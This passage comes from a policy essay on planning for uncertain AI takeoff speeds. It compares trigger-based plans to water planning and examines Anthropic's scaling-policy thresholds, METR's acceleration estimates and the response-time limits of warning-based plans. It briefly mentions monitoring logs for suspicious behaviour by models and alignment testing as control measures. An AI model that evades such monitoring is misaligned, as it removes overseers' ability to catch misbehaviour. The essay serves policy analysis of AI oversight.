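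The team also tested four packages of measures. Each made shortages less common, but none eliminated the risk. Cities and farms needed to conserve water early in nearly all the futures, while expensive projects such as desalination could wait until the river's condition showed whether they were necessary.

Analysts could apply the same steps to takeoff, using existing models to generate possible futures. They could vary the returns to research effort, the need for computing power and the speed at which companies adopt AI, then test how well policies such as security standards or a fund for displaced workers perform. They might find that a policy fails whenever takeoff lasts less than two years and only one company has the best AI. That would be much more useful to a minister than an average takeoff estimate of 5.5 years.

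But water planners had a tested simulation of their river. Nobody has anything similar for takeoff, and a policy that survives every simulated future may still fail in one that the modellers didn't think of. Analysts can also reintroduce probabilities by accident. If they say that a policy fails in 30% of the futures, readers will take this as a 30% chance of failure, although that figure depends on which futures the analysts decided to include.

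### Plans tied to warning signs

The Colorado planners left expensive projects until later, and a government could do the same with AI. Suppose it makes a few cheap preparations now and finishes them only if it sees signs of acceleration. This plan costs 5 in a slow takeoff and 18 in a moderate one. In a fast takeoff it costs 45 if the signs appear in time and 95 if they don't.

For someone who puts the probability of a fast takeoff at 8%, this plan is better than both waiting and full preparation, even if the warning always comes too late. For someone who puts it at 20%, the plan is better than full preparation if the chance of a timely warning is above 44%. The two could therefore agree on a plan without agreeing on a probability, provided they both trust the warning.

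Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) is a plan of this kind. AI can meet its threshold for automated research in two ways. The first is if Anthropic's models could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. The second is if progress in AI capabilities becomes twice as fast as both the rate Anthropic would expect without much help from AI and the fastest rate it has seen without such help over at least three generations of models. The second also requires that automation plausibly caused much of the doubling and that the trend would likely lead to further acceleration.

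Anthropic earlier described the doubling as two years of progress in one, but clarified the wording in April 2026 because some readers thought it might mean doubling researchers' productivity. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, estimates that AI would have to speed up researchers' work four- to ninefold to double overall progress, because progress also depends on computing power for training and experiments. If the threshold were doubled productivity, AI would reach it much sooner.

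Even with a clear definition, people disagreed about whether Anthropic had crossed the threshold. Its August risk report put the acceleration below a factor of two. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, reports that METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from the figures in the report's private version, and that most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking the July models had not crossed the threshold. METR's October estimate was 1.9, with a 95% range of 1.5 to 2.8, according to The Indian Express. That range is too wide to show whether the true factor is above or below 2. Cotra, who works at METR but did not work on its assessment, concluded that Anthropic had probably already crossed the threshold.

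On 9 November Anthropic said that its newest released model did not seem to meet the threshold. The next day it told investors that the company had met it, based on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress. Zinner points out that both statements can be true, because the first is about a single model and the second is about where the research is heading. The policy sensibly lets expectations count, since benchmark scores lag behind progress. Anthropic admitted in early November that it had recognised an earlier significant acceleration only afterwards. But outsiders can't check its expectations, because Anthropic has not published the forecasts behind them.

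### What happens after the alarm

A warning sign is useful only if it leads to action. Until February 2026, Anthropic's policy required it to stop training at certain thresholds unless it could be certain that the AI would be safe, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. One executive said it made little sense to promise this alone while competitors raced ahead. Under the current policy, Anthropic plans to pursue ambitious security research, keep central logs of all critical AI development and use AI to search them for suspicious behaviour by people or models. It also plans to test its models' alignment systematically and publish risk reports with outside review. It recommends much stronger protections for the whole industry but does not promise to provide them alone. It promises to delay development as needed if it has clear evidence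 that no competitor will soon have a comparable model.

On 30 November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had moved the start of training for its next major model from November to January and was transferring more than 100 additional staff to safety projects. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that Amodei described this as a precaution and not a response to any incident. The delay may not have resulted from the plan, since *Same Song, New Ticker* notes that the company had already told investors about a delay of more than a month on 26 October, two weeks before it said it had met the threshold. The same critic objects that nobody outside the company can confirm the original date or the new one. Outsiders also cannot check whether Anthropic follows its new rule against using its most advanced models for capabilities research in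 the first 14 days after training. A competitor deciding whether to slow down in return would have to trust Anthropic about both the dates and the rule.

The more basic weakness is time. A plan tied to a warning sign works only if:

time to notice + time to decide + time to act < time left

If the plan's three steps take three, two and twelve months, it needs 17 months, which fits within a five-year takeoff but not a one-year one. Cotra warns that if the current acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation gives superintelligence within a year.

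*Takeoff speeds presentation at Anthropic* suggests that software progress might become ten times faster once AI can fully automate AI research, possibly just as extremely dangerous abilities appear. Anthropic's procedures would look very slow at that pace. Outside reviewers have 30 days to comment on a risk report, and in that time AI software would advance as much as it used to in ten months. Anthropic publishes the reports every three to six months, which would equal two and a half to five years of progress at the old rate. METR's eleven-week investigation would equal about two years.

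An earlier alarm would leave more time, and Anthropic's policy says that lower thresholds with milder responses might be sensible. But it would also produce more false alarms, and a company that has already paused for two of them may ignore the third warning. It may be better to shorten the response by doing its slowest parts in advance. Governments could pass a law that gives inspectors access to AI companies but takes full effect only when progress reaches a stated speed, and companies could build secure computing centres before they have a model that needs one. These preparations require money and effort even if takeoff turns out to be slow, so the government in the example would still have to decide how much to prepare now, but for fewer measures.
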